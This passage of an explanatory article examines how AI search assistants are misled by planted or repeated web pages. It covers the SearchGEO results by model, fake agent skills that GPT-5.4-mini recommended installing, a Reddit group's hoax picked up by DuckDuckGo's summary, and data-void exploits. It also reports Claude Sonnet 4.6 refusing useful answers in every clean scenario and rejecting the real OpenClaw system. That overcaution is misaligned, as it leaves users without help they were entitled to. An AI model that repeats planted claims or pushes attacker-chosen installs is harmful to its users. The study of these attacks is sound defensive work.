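NPR did not record how many websites carried each claim, but some of its examples are relevant to the three explanations. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot rejected a question that assumed this was true, so repetition did not deceive them in that case. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in answers that debunked a claim. Those sources may have misled it, or there may have been little else to find, which would explain both the citations and the failures.

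In a working paper, Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found more errors where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. When these conditions occur together, their effects are hard to separate. Adding a good source does not always help. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked about particular claims, several models gave it misinformation both before and after it published articles on them.

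### Finding the origin, or the wrong one

Some assistants trace repeated claims to an origin. When NPR's testers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it said the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a separate NewsGuard test in Mandarin, Copilot answered a similar question by citing AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites in a network that the French government had identified. Copilot therefore used at least one page from this network of copied sites, but it is unclear whether the other 12 sites carried the story or affected the answer.

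Tracing a claim to its origin, as a careful reader should, can also lead to an origin that the attacker made up. A network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI told the testers that the claim came from a report by the magazine, which had never published one. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation.

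The clearest case of repetition outweighing a good source involved reputable newspapers, not planted websites. In June 2025 several outlets, including *The Telegraph*, spread a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied it, saying its tracking data showed no flight in Iranian airspace. NewsGuard reports that chatbots still presented the claim as fact, and blames the large number of reports in search results. That explanation is plausible, and the case resembles the ordinary news copying described earlier, but the chatbots may have relied more on the newspapers' reputations than on their number, or may never have retrieved the denial.

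### What happens when the number of pages changes

An experiment can control how many planted pages an assistant sees. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test in which a search assistant answers 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers saved ten real Google results for each request and replaced up to three with pages promoting a product or service chosen by the attacker. An attack succeeded if the assistant recommended that product or service.

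The table gives success rates for six of the 13 models and the average for all 13. In the third column, what appears to be an institution, a news site and a forum each recommend the product without mentioning one another. In the last column, a review cites the official-looking page, and a forum post cites both.

| Model | One official-looking page | Three apparently separate pages | Three pages that cite one another |
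|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 73% | 66% |
| Average of 13 models | 14% | 25% | 37% |

The pages in the last column openly depend on one another, so a reader who counted origins would give the review and the forum post little extra weight. Yet the chain did at least as well as the three apparently separate pages on all ten non-Gemini models.

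With Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers varied the number of planted pages. One page succeeded on 39% of requests, two different pages on 55%, and three on 77%. Showing the same official-looking page two or three times instead of once made almost no difference. For this model, extra pages therefore mattered only if they looked like different sources, although one page alone still succeeded about half as often as three. Moving the planted pages down the list also made almost no difference.

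This is the best evidence that extra planted pages can change an answer, but it doesn't show whether they outweighed good sources. The genuine results recommended other products and presumably never mentioned the attacker's, so they didn't warn against it. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had already gotten the pages into the search results, and they published none of them on the live web.

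A further test suggests that AI assistants are much easier to deceive when they lack other information. The researchers invented add-ons, or "skills", for three AI agent systems and planted three pages recommending each skill. The same attack had almost never deceived GPT-5.4-mini about ordinary products, but the model accepted 17 of the 18 fake skills and gave users the command to install them. It may have had enough information about ordinary products to ignore the planted pages, but none about the invented skills.

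Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fake skills, and in the main test it had flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated. But it was so cautious that it gave no useful answer in any of ten scenarios with no planted pages. In eight of them, it rejected the real agent system OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe.

### When one page may be enough

A case from June 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether copies caused a real deception. DuckDuckGo's AI summary told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts absurd falsehoods for AI systems to pick up, had invented the story. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* calls it a synchronised attack and quotes one of several posts that spread the story, so the attack involved more than one planted report.

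The answer, however, cited only one false article, from a site called WKNA49. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer's other source was an unrelated ABC News report. The company acknowledged that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer. The Reddit posts may have supplied WKNA49 with its story, or made the story easier to find, without themselves making the feature more likely to repeat it. Nobody has published a test of whether the feature would have given the same answer without the posts.

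An attacker can create a data void even about a famous person by inventing an event. Few outlets would have had a reason to report that Trump had not died of rabies. Thousands of articles about his activities after 7 June would have contradicted the story, but a search for his death from rabies would favour the pages that described it.

Advertisers have a commercial reason to learn *generative engine optimization* (GEO), the practice of writing and publishing pages so that AI search will use them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) identified 13 providers of such services. The researchers bought one inexpensive placement and followed that single page from payment to publication to a citation in AI search. A bought page can therefore reach an answer on the live web, but one purchase isn't enough to estimate how often this works.

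*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies how attackers could use the same techniques to exploit data voids. It lists five features that make models more likely to retrieve and cite a page: accurate technical terms, an early summary, citations, statistics and safety guidance. An attacker can put all five into one false article about Pellow Valves, and a copy detector would have nothing to compare it with.
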